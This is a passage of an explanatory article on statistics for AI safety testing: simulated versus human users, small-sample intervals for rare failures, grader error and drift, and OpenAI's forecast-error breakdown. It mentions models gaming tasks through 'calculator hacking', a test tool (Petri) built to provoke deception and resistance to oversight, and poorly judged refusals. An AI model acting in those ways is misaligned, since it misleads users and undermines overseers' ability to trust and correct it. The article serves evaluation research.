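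| At fault | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 22 | 11 |
| Customer | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

The assistant was at least partly at fault in 23 of the 45 simulated failures and 16 of the 45 human ones. On these 18 tasks, it failed in 50% of simulated conversations and about 55% of those with US participants. Multiplying these figures suggests that the assistant's own mistakes contributed to failure in roughly 26% of conversations with simulated customers and 19% of those with people. The samples are too small to establish that difference, but there is no sign that simulators made the assistant's own errors rarer. Part of the reason for "easy mode" may be that language models follow written instructions more exactly than paid participants do. Still, real customers can also be vague or mistaken, and a good assistant should cope with some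 of that.

The success rate with people also varies between groups. In the same study, GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. This 11-point gap is larger than the 9-point gap between the most and least lenient of the four simulated customers. The participants in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* all lived in the United States, and 66% were White.

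τ-bench's scoring adds more uncertainty. Earlier audits found faults in some tasks and in how the benchmark scores them. The participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check successful, and 33% of those that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. The 63.6% is therefore the rate at which the assistant passed the check, which may differ from the rate at which it satisfied its customers. Since people and simulators faced the same tasks and the same check, the comparison between them is safer than either rate alone.

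### A bias that disappeared with fine-tuning

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested whether more realistic simulated users give a more accurate estimate. They fine-tuned a user simulator for conversational search until a classifier could no longer distinguish its messages from people's. They then ran keyword searches with queries from this simulator, from prompted simulators and from people.

They scored the top five results with nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. People's own queries averaged 0.016 on 116 turns from a 2024 collection and 0.080 on 41 turns from 2023. The table shows how much higher each simulator scored than people did.

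| Source of the query | Average words | Bias, 2024 | Bias, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 28 | +0.136 | +0.009 |
| Default, cut to length | 11 | +0.071 | −0.042 |
| Prompt for short messages | 9 | +0.087 | −0.028 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 12 | +0.014 | +0.015 |

In the 2024 collection, the default simulator greatly overstated how well the search engine served people. Shortening its queries removed at most about half of the bias. Only the fine-tuned simulator's bias was small enough to be consistent with zero.

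The difference could change a decision to release the system. If a company required a score of at least 0.05, the system would pass when tested with the default simulator (0.15) but fail with people (0.02) or the fine-tuned simulator (0.03). People's queries found nothing relevant on 86% of the turns. On those same turns, the default simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned simulator's queries 14% of the time.

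No simulator had a detectable bias in the easier 2023 collection, although 41 turns may have been too few to reveal a modest one. The 2024 result may also depend on the search method. People leave out what they have already said, so a search engine that used the earlier conversation to complete their queries would probably give them better results and narrow the gap.

This is more encouraging than the near-zero correlation among the τ-bench simulators. The two results may be compatible, because every τ-bench simulator was far from human behaviour. A simulator can also become more human-like in ways that have little effect on the outcome, as GPT-5-mini did when it became less polite. Zerhoudi and colleagues' fine-tuning changed the content of the queries as well as their style, and a query's content largely determines what a search returns.

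### When rankings hold

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that their system also ranked search engines much as NIST's relevance judgements did. It put about 83% of pairs of systems in the same order in a 2023 collection of 12 systems, and about 95% in the 2024 and 2025 collections. Among the six systems closest in quality in 2023, the agreement could have been due to chance. They report that the ranking does not depend on which simulator writes the query, but the ranking comes from a model that judges the retrieved passages, so the simulated user's wording has little chance to affect it.

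*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test, because its simulators hold whole conversations with the assistants. First, 107 crowd workers used nine assistants for maths tutoring or for writing a document, and rated the assistants. Eleven versions of a simulator based on GPT-4o then repeated the tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants in those conversations.

For maths tutoring, the nine assistants ranked in much the same order with all 11 versions of the simulated student as they did with people. The Spearman correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest came from a basic prompt whose simulated students wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people, so the students evidently didn't have to be realistic to separate the better tutors from the worse ones. Realism helped more when each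 assistant's results were split by problem difficulty. There, a description of the user's interaction style raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77.

For document writing, the rank correlations fell to between 0.17 and 0.47, too low to distinguish from chance with only nine assistants. People had given most of the assistants similar ratings, apart from two weak models from the Phi-3 family, so there was little difference to rank them by. The Pearson correlation, which accounts for the size of the gaps between ratings, stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. That pattern would arise if the simulators reliably identified the weak models and ordered the rest almost at random.

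These were quality ratings, which may behave differently from rates of rare safety failures. The τ-bench human studies can't resolve this, because each tested only one assistant with people and so produced no human ranking to compare with.

### Two very different safety tests agree

Sheahan and Carroll compared a ranking based on real users' messages with one based on synthetic conversations. For 10,000 WildChat prompts, they sampled replies from 15 models made by four companies. They then had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a fixed list of faults.

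The other ranking came from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates entire multi-turn conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. Jan Leike had published its scores in a chart. Sheahan and Carroll could match 11 models, though they had to infer some of the names from release dates. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

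The agreement between WildChat and Petri is striking because WildChat's conversations are mostly short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. WildChat may detect a broad safety signal that extends to the serious misbehaviour Petri tests for. Or Petri's overall score may depend heavily on common faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, which WildChat would also reveal. In that case, we could learn little from the agreement about how either test ranks models on rare, serious behaviour.

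Release dates may also contribute to the agreement between the two sets of results. Both show a similar trend over time, so if newer models generally do better, two tests could agree closely without measuring quite the same thing.

The judge, GPT-5.4, may also favour other OpenAI models, which share its policies and safety training. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3 and found almost the same order, with 5 of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against a large bias, because Anthropic's researchers produced the Petri scores separately.

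Rankings on particular behaviours were less stable than the overall rankings. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models by how often each showed a given fault, once in WildChat replays and once in production. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57 across 18 categories, which is clearly better than chance but far below the 0.973 for the overall rankings.

### Whether a behaviour exists

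GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in WildChat replays. The default search simulator was biased, but it produced failed searches too. On the turns where people found nothing relevant, its queries found nothing 43% of the time. In both cases a tester would have learned that the fault existed, although the search simulator gave a badly wrong rate.

The simulated customer can also cause a failure. In Seshadri and colleagues' sample, it was solely responsible for 18 of the 45 failures. Some simulators even switch roles. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Someone therefore has to read the transcript before counting a failure against the assistant.

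A generator can also miss something the assistant does with people. Seshadri and colleagues included three tasks that GPT-4o had failed in all five simulated runs, and US participants completed them 30.8% of the time. Selection probably explains some of this difference, because the researchers chose the tasks for those five failures, and an assistant that completes a task 30% of the time will still fail five runs in a row about 17% of the time. Even so, a tester who relied on those runs would have wrongly concluded that the assistant could not do the tasks.

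A finding that a behaviour exists is therefore the most likely to hold with a different generator, provided that the tester has confirmed the behaviour in the transcript. An overall ranking often holds when the assistants differ clearly, but much less reliably when they are close or when the ranking concerns a single fault. A failure rate measured with one generator should not be applied to another, or to real users, without a check against conversations with people. The 3 failures in the invented sample of 30 could establish that the assistant sometimes fails in long advice conversations, but a different generator might well have produced one failure or six.

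## What do a few failures, or none, in a small fresh sample show?

Even with the same generator, a second batch of 30 conversations could contain more or fewer failures than the first. If the invented assistant fails in exactly 10% of the generator's conversations, a batch of 30 contains three failures only 24% of the time, none 4% of the time, and six or more 7% of the time. The tester sees one of these counts and has to infer which failure rates could plausibly have produced it.

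### No failures

Suppose that the assistant fails in a share p of the generator's conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that all n conversations pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits a clean sample reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a sample of 30 conversations contains no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 9.5%. At any higher rate, fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain no failures. The sample doesn't rule out lower rates. An assistant that fails in 5% of conversations would show no failures in 21% of samples this size, and one that fails in 2% would show none in 55%.

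Taking logarithms gives an approximation that doesn't need a calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Conversations, all clean | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
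| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

The last row is about the size of the WildChat sample in which OpenAI looked for rare misbehaviour. (Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a sample at all requires extrapolation, which needs further assumptions.)

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has had no complications in 30 operations may still have a complication rate of nearly one in ten.

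A tester can use the same equation to plan a sample size. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug whose initial doses cause irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If none of the patients given an added treatment loses hearing, seven is the smallest sample that can show with 90% confidence that the treatment lowers that rate, because 0.69⁷ is below 0.10 and 0.69⁶ is not.

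A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence needs 299 conversations with no failures. Even an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would fail at least once in 299 conversations 78% of the time, and the tester would then need a larger sample to show that the rate is below 1%.

The limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators tell companies to use the rule of three when they assign a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in the trials. This can make the side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, someone who reports "up to 10%" after 30 clean conversations has learned almost nothing about the assistant, because the 10% comes from the sample size.

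### Error bars that vanish

Many published evaluations calculate their error bars differently. They take the observed rate p̂, which is the number of failures k divided by n, and report

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. With no failures, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This happens because the formula estimates uncertainty from the variation within the sample, and a sample without failures has none. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians, states that the usual approximate methods cannot be applied in this case. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the old one, doesn't help, because resampling 30 passes yields only passes.

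With three failures in 30, the formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 20.7%. The negative lower limit is impossible, and the upper limit is too low.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

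The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over all possible success rates, most of them far from the extremes. Safety testers usually deal with failure rates near zero, where the formula performs much worse. If the true failure rate is 10% and the sample has 30 conversations, as in the invented case, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 81% of the time. If the true rate is 1% and the sample has 100 conversations, that drops to 63%.

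Larger sets can have the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues warn about evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, but they name no cutoff, because it depends on the case. Even with 400 items, the invented fixed set produces no failures 44% of the time, and the usual error bar then has zero width.

### Intervals that work for small counts

Three other methods give sensible intervals. The Wilson interval tries out every possible true rate, works out the standard error that this rate would imply, and keeps the rate if the observed one lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The limits are

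[k + z²/2 ± z √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, 95% interval uses the binomial distribution directly. For a sample with k failures, its lower limit is the failure rate at which k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what one believed about the rate before seeing the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the distribution after k failures in n conversations is

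Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k),

and the interval contains its middle 95%. Given that prior, one can say that the true rate lies in the interval with 95% probability. A confidence interval doesn't permit that statement. Its 95% describes how often the method succeeds over repeated samples.

| Failures | Usual formula | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 400 | 0–0% | 0–0.92% | 0–0.95% | 0.01–0.92% |
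| 0 in 30 | 0–0% | 0–11.6% | 0–11.4% | 0.1–11.2% |
| 1 in 30 | −3.1–9.8% | 0.1–17.2% | 0.6–16.7% | 0.8–16.7% |
| 3 in 30 | −0.7–20.7% | 2.1–26.5% | 3.5–25.6% | 3.6–25.8% |

The upper limits for samples with no failures are higher here than the 9.5% and 0.75% above because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. In their simulations, both came close to the intended coverage even in small samples, while the exact interval was wider than necessary. But the exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, which may justify some extra width for someone who has to defend a safety claim. The choice hardly matters in the invented case, where all three methods give a range for the failure rate of about one in 30 to one in four.

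The Bayesian interval is more contentious because someone has to choose the prior. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a uniform prior, so that the data alone determine the result, and consider more specific priors hard to justify. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, favour more specific priors when a sample contains no events, arguing that priors meant to express ignorance can then give conflicting results. After 0 failures in 30, a uniform prior gives an average estimate of 1/32, or 3.1%. The Jeffreys prior, also standard and also meant to add no information, gives about half that, 0.5/31 or 1.6%.

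Winkler and colleagues would have the tester include earlier evidence in the estimate. If that evidence is worth r′ failures in n′ conversations, the updated average is (k + r′)/(n + n′). Suitable evidence is hard to find for a fresh sample. The fixed set's record of 0 failures in 400 consists almost entirely of short exchanges, so it provides very little evidence about long ones. Adding it to a uniform prior would lower the estimate after 3 failures in 30 from 12.5% to 0.9%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, suggest using an older version's results as the prior for a newer version, which is more reasonable when both versions answer the same questions.

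Good prior information can make a small sample useful. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, knew how often each of six models answered each of 50 questions correctly. Using 20 of these questions, they could place a new model between two of the six with a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the ranking became ambiguous. The six models' success rates ranged from 14% to 82%, so the models on either side of the new one were far apart. There are no earlier results like these for newly generated conversations.

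### Comparing two counts

The fixed set had no failures in 400 and the fresh sample had 3 in 30. Fisher's exact test asks how surprising this split would be if the two sources had the same failure rate. There are 3 failures among 430 conversations, and under that assumption any 3 of the 430 are equally likely to be the ones that failed. The chance that all 3 fall among the fresh 30 is

(30/430) × (29/429) × (28/428) ≈ 0.0003.

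With 2 failures in the fresh sample the p-value would be 0.005, and with only 1 it would be 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A single failure among the 30 would therefore show that the behaviour occurs, but would be weak evidence that the two rates differ.

The difference can't be stated as a ratio, because that would mean dividing 10% by zero. A moderate number of events in one group and none in the other can still be clear evidence of a difference, though *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* notes that researchers often conclude from such a result that their sample was too small. In the invented case, chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the test cannot show whether the cause is the inputs, the grader or a change in the model.

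Two small samples are much harder to tell apart. Suppose one generator produces 3 failures in 30 and another produces none in 30. If the rates were equal, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 24% of the time. The Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives a 94% probability that the first generator's rate is higher, below the 97.5% needed for a two-sided 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. The calculation also assumes, before seeing the data, that the two rates are unrelated, although both describe the same assistant.

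If one generator produces no failures in 30 conversations, the difference is significant at the 5% level only when the other produces at least 6 in 30, since 5 give a p-value of 0.052. A generator with a true failure rate of 10% produces 6 or more only 7% of the time, so a tester comparing two batches of 30 will nearly always miss a difference between 10% and zero. With 100 conversations from each generator, 6 failures against none are still enough, and a generator with a true rate of 10% produces at least that many 94% of the time.

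Both common ways of making this comparison tend to be cautious. Bowyer and colleagues report that Fisher's test is overly conservative in small samples, so its true rate of false alarms is lower than the stated rate. Hariri and colleagues propose a stricter rule, declaring no winner while the two models' Bayesian intervals overlap. For 6 failures in 30 against 0 in 30, the intervals overlap slightly even though Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.024.

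### Related conversations

All these calculations treat the 30 conversations as independent, but testers often write a few scenarios and generate several conversations from each. If the assistant mishandles one conversation about leaving a job, it will probably mishandle others built from the same scenario, so the later ones add less information.

For scenarios of equal size, with m conversations each and a correlation of ρ between the results within a scenario, the sample carries about as much information as

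n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent conversations. With 30 conversations from 5 scenarios, m is 6. At a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 30/2.5, or 12. A clean sample would then exclude only rates above about 22%, instead of 9.5%. The Wilson interval for a 10% failure rate would widen from 3.5–25.6% to roughly 2–37%.

In practice the tester has to estimate the correlation, and five scenarios are too few to do it well. A common remedy, which Bowyer and colleagues tested, adjusts the standard error for results that rise and fall together within a group:

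SE² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − p̂)(yⱼ − p̂).

Here y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different conversations from the same scenario. For 3 failures in 30, the unadjusted standard error is 5.5 percentage points. The adjusted figure is 8.9 points if all 3 failures come from one scenario and 3.7 points if they come from three different scenarios. The adjustment depends heavily on which scenarios the three failures happened to come from, and it is zero when there are no failures.

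In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both the usual intervals and the adjusted ones contained the true value less often than they should in small clustered samples. Intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each group of questions its own success rate reached the intended coverage. The researchers generated their data from the same kind of model, which favours the Bayesian method, but the method also performed well when they drew the overall success rates from other distributions.

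The interpretation also depends on which scenarios the failures came from. If all 3 came from one scenario, then 1 scenario in 5 caused trouble, and the exact interval for the share of troublesome scenarios runs from 0.5% to 72%. The tester may have found a specific weakness, perhaps one that is easy to fix, but knows very little about long advice conversations in general.

Rerunning the same conversations doesn't replace sampling new ones. Hariri and colleagues run a model many times on each question and calculate an interval for its average success on those questions. More runs narrow the interval, but it still describes only those questions. Similarly, thirty new replies to one user message would show only how reliably the assistant handles that message.

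### Many behaviours, early stopping and chosen batches

Evaluators usually look for more than one fault. Suppose a tester checks the 30 conversations for 20 categories of misbehaviour and finds none. For any single category, the tester can exclude rates above 9.5% with 95% confidence. That confidence does not extend to all 20 categories together. If every true rate were 9.5% and the categories were independent, at least one category would show no failures by chance 64% of the time.

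A simple correction is to divide the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. This works even when the categories are related, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. With 20 categories, each is allowed a 0.25% chance of error instead of 5%, and the upper limit for every category rises to 18%.

The correction also applies to comparisons. If the invented tester had looked at 20 behaviours and reported the one with the biggest gap, the p-value of 0.0003 would become 0.006, which is still strong evidence. The p-value for two failures in 30 would rise from 0.005 to 0.09, which is weak evidence. A tester can reduce the correction by naming the behaviour of interest before generating the conversations.

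The decision to stop testing can also distort the estimated failure rate, even when the failures are genuine. Suppose a tester generates conversations one at a time, stops at the first failure and reports one failure out of the total. If the true rate is 10%, the reported rates will average 26%, because a failure in the first conversation counts as 100% and one in the second as 50%.

A tester who plans to stop at the third failure can correct for this by subtracting one from both the number of failures and the number of conversations. If the third failure comes in the thirtieth conversation, the corrected estimate is 2/29, or 6.9%, and the exact interval runs from 2.1% to about 23%. A tester who had planned on 30 conversations would report 10% and an interval up to 26.5%. Because the same data give different results under the two plans, a report needs to state the plan. The Beta formula gives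 both testers the same Bayesian interval, but its 95% coverage is an average over rates drawn from the prior and may not hold for a particular true rate.

Hariri and colleagues suggest a subtler stopping rule, which is to keep adding samples until the interval is narrow enough. This has a drawback for rare failures, because the interval is narrowest when there are none in the sample. With a target width of 12 percentage points, a tester could stop after 30 conversations without a failure, but would have to continue if there had been even one. The test would therefore end early only when the tester had a lucky start.

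Choosing among finished batches distorts the result more. If the true failure rate is 2% and someone runs 20 batches of 30 and publishes the worst, there is a 36% chance that it contains 3 or more failures. If the true rate is 10% and a developer publishes the best of 20 such batches, there is a 58% chance that it contains none. Readers can guard against both if they know how many batches the tester ran, since pooling them all removes the selection.

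### Wrong verdicts from the grader

So far every failure has been real and every real failure has been counted. Actual graders make mistakes in both directions. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable conversations that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the share of conversations flagged is

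q = ps + (1 − p)f,

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Correcting for the grader's errors can change the estimated failure rate a lot, even in the invented case. Suppose the grader flags 3 of 30 conversations, catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of conversations without one. The estimated failure rate then drops from 10% to (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 5.9%. With this grader, an assistant that never failed would still get three or more flags in 19% of batches of 30.

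When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures even if the grader's false-alarm rate is low. At a true rate of 0.035%, about what OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, 100,000 replies would contain 35 real failures. A grader with 90% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 32 of them, along with about 100 acceptable replies, so only 24% of its flags would be correct. At a true rate of 10%, 99% of the same grader's flags would be correct.

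The tester needs to know f to use the formula, but f is hard to measure for a good grader. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a screening test for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps 1 newborn in 250,000. The first positive result came after about 13,000 babies had tested negative. If the test never gave false alarms, the baby who tested positive certainly had the disorder. But by the rule of three, 13,000 negative results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3 in 13,000, and at that rate the probability that the baby had the disorder was only 1.7%.

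Smith and colleagues' Bayesian calculation gave a single answer, a 5.3% probability that Casey was ill. They started with an average false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and lowered it to 1 in 14,000 after the clean results. Follow-up tests showed that Casey did not have the disorder. The example also shows why Winkler and colleagues distrust deliberately cautious limits. Here, setting the false-alarm rate high to be cautious makes a real illness look less likely.

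Reading the transcript is the equivalent of a follow-up test. With 3 flags this takes a few minutes, and with 30 conversations a person can read them all, including those the grader passed. Reading only the flagged ones would remove false alarms but would not find the failures the grader missed, which matter most when the count is zero. If a grader never raises false alarms but catches only half of real failures, 30 conversations without a flag rule out only true failure rates above 19%, twice the limit for a grader that catches every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

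### One failure against a clean sample

A single confirmed failure proves that the assistant can fail in that way, regardless of the sample size or how many clean tests came before. The tester doesn't need a p-value for this conclusion, and it holds however they chose the batch or decided when to stop testing.

A sample with no failures cannot prove that the assistant never fails, and a small one is only weak evidence for it. An assistant that never fails is certain to produce 30 clean conversations, but one that fails 2% of the time still has a 55% chance of doing so. The result therefore favours a zero failure rate over a 2% rate by a factor of only 1.8, and over a 0.1% rate by a factor of 1.03. Carter and Woolson warn researchers against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because limited data contain no adverse events.

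Seeing a failure in a small sample proves that it can occur but gives little information about how often it does. With 1 failure in 30 conversations, the exact interval runs from 0.08%, or about one conversation in 1,200, to 17%. Even the lower rate might be enough for a developer to delay a release over a serious fault, such as help with a weapon, but the developer would probably want more conversations before deciding what to do about a mild one, such as needless flattery.

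### Whose conversations the interval describes

The exact interval for the invented fixed set is 0–0.92%, which contains that set's expected failure rate of 0.2%. The interval for the fresh sample is 2.1–26.5%, which contains the generator's rate of 10%. Both intervals worked as intended, but neither contains the live rate of 2.08%.

If the tester generated 3,000 conversations and found 300 failures, the interval would narrow to about 9–11%, still far from the live rate. All the formulas here assume a random sample from the population of interest, but a generator's output is a random sample only of the conversations that generator produces.

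The same limit applies to conversations with real people. Zero failures in 100,000 WildChat replays would rule out failure rates above 3 in 100,000 for requests like those in WildChat. It would not rule them out for current live traffic, and Williams and colleagues do not consider public data a substitute for that traffic.

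## How can one tell whether the inputs caused the gap?

Chance is a poor explanation for 0 failures in 400 against 3 in 30, but the different inputs may not be the cause either. If the tester ran the two sets weeks apart, the developer may have changed the model, its system prompt or its tools in between, and the grader may have changed too. To attribute the gap to the inputs, the tester has to hold everything else constant.

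| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Grader | Grade the stored replies from the old test again with today's grader |
| Model version | Give the same prompts to both versions |
| System prompt | Run one version with the old prompt and the new one |
| Sampling settings | Match the temperature and reasoning effort, and repeat a run to see how much it varies by chance |
| Tools | Send the same requests with live, simulated and missing tools |
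| Inputs | Match everything above, then compare the two sets |

### A changed grader

It makes sense to check the grader first, because the old replies are already on file and a new grader can change the result a great deal. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini reviewed the same research papers. The later Opus's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than the earlier version's, and the later Gemini's was 53 points lower. Repeating a run changed the verdict on at most five papers.

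Newer graders aren't always stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a specific assessment of each. If a safety grader similarly passed everything, its 0 failures in 400 would look like a clean result. A tester can guard against this by adding a few known failures to the set and checking that the grader flags them.

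A grader can also change without notice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that some vendors' model names are aliases, so the same name may later refer to a different model. In that study, every judge scored the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end. These checks were mainly meant to catch changes in a judge's scoring, but they revealed that one judge had stopped answering.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, built a monitoring system on the same idea. The current grader regularly rescores a set of human-labelled items. The items and labels never change, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the labels shifts by more than chance would explain, the grader must have changed. When Li switched the grader from one version of Gemini to another, the system correctly attributed the shift to the grader in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating a significance test whenever a new score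 arrives, gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

The frozen items need to resemble the conversations in dispute. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed set, but by only 0.11 on a broader pool, and the 0.11 could have been due to chance. A set of labelled short exchanges might similarly fail to show that a grader had become stricter about long conversations.

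### Rerun, regrade, then change one factor

The tester should next rerun the fixed set with the same model, settings and grader as the fresh sample. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5's fixed-test scores with those of later models, they recalculated the GPT-5 scores because OpenAI had changed its graders since first publishing them.

In the invented example, where only the inputs differ, a rerun would produce at most two failures 96% of the time. If six items that used to pass now failed, and no item that used to fail now passed, chance would be unlikely to explain the change (p = 0.03). Something other than the choice of inputs would then have changed.

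The tester should then mix the replies from both sets, remove any labels and dates, and have one grader judge them in random order. A human grader who knows which conversations are new may examine them more closely, and a model grader may be updated between grading sessions. Blinding is unlikely to be complete, because the grader may recognise a generator's conversations by their long, polite messages. Someone should therefore also read the 3 failures.

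Even an unchanged result on the fixed set doesn't rule out a change in the model. With only four long conversations in the set, a version that had become worse at long conversations could easily pass them all. The old version therefore has to answer the fresh conversations as well. Suppose, in a variation on the invented case, that the old version failed in only 1% of long conversations:

| Expected failure rate | Fixed set | Fresh conversations |
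|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.1% | 1% |
| New version | 0.2% | 10% |

A tester who changes the version first and then the inputs would attribute 0.1 percentage points of the rise to the version and 9.8 to the inputs. In the opposite order, the inputs would account for 0.9 points and the version for 9. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because most of the rise comes from combining the new version with long conversations. Changing one factor at a time can hide this unless the tester measures all four combinations of version and inputs.

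If a simulator wrote the user messages in the fresh conversations, those messages depend on what the assistant said. The tester can keep each prefix fixed and have the assistant's old version write only the next reply, but the history will then contain the new version's replies. The tester can instead rerun the simulator with the old version, but then the two versions no longer receive the same messages. If the two methods give different results, the assistant's earlier replies probably matter.

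System prompts are also difficult to test because adding an instruction makes the prompt longer and changes its format. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of a grader the same facts about each proposal, the gap between the versions changed only slightly, and a comparison with irrelevant facts in the same format showed that the format caused the change. A tester who suspects a new instruction can similarly replace it with an irrelevant one of the same length.

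### How OpenAI separated the inputs from the environment

Williams and colleagues used this approach to find out why their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong. The errors could have come from differences between the test environment and the live service, or from the inputs, since the replayed conversations were with GPT-5.2.

To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to prefixes from its own later conversations. They could then make three comparisons:

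| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's replies to its own prefixes, against its live replies | Test environment and live service | Environment error |
| GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2 prefixes, against its replies to its own | Source of the prefixes | Prefix error |
| GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2 prefixes, against its live replies | Both | Full forecast error |

The errors multiply. If F is the forecast rate from GPT-5.2 prefixes, O the rate from GPT-5.4's own prefixes, and L the live rate, then

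L/F = (O/F) × (L/O).

O/F reflects the change in prefixes, and L/O reflects the difference in environment. Suppose F is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, O is 20 and L is 12. The change in prefixes doubles the rate, while the difference in environment lowers it by 40%. The forecast is off by a factor of only 1.2 because the two errors nearly cancel. Williams and colleagues found that errors can cancel like this in their data, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the test environment is realistic.

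The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The largest actual error was 21×, for calculator hacking, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to that error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the test replies through a different sampling pipeline from the one used for live traffic. They have since fixed this mismatch.

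This doesn't show that inputs rarely matter, because both groups of prefixes came from ChatGPT users a few months apart, whereas the invented fixed set and fresh sample share almost no types of conversation. The prefix comparison also mixes changes in what users asked with changes in the assistant's earlier replies, which GPT-5.2 wrote in one group and GPT-5.4 wrote in the other. For the rarest behaviours, chance may account for part of either error.

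The timing of a test matters too. In the median category, failure rates varied more during one model's deployment than between models, but at the upper end of the range they varied more between models. Updates to system prompts make both patterns hard to interpret. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period and now think more recent ones might have given better forecasts. A tester can avoid some of this uncertainty by running both sets in the same week and drawing any live sample from that week too.

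### Can a classifier tell the sets apart?

Once everything else matches, the tester can examine the inputs themselves. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a general method:

1. Take equal numbers of examples from both sets and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the others to predict the source.
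4. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.
5. Calculate how often guessing would do at least as well.

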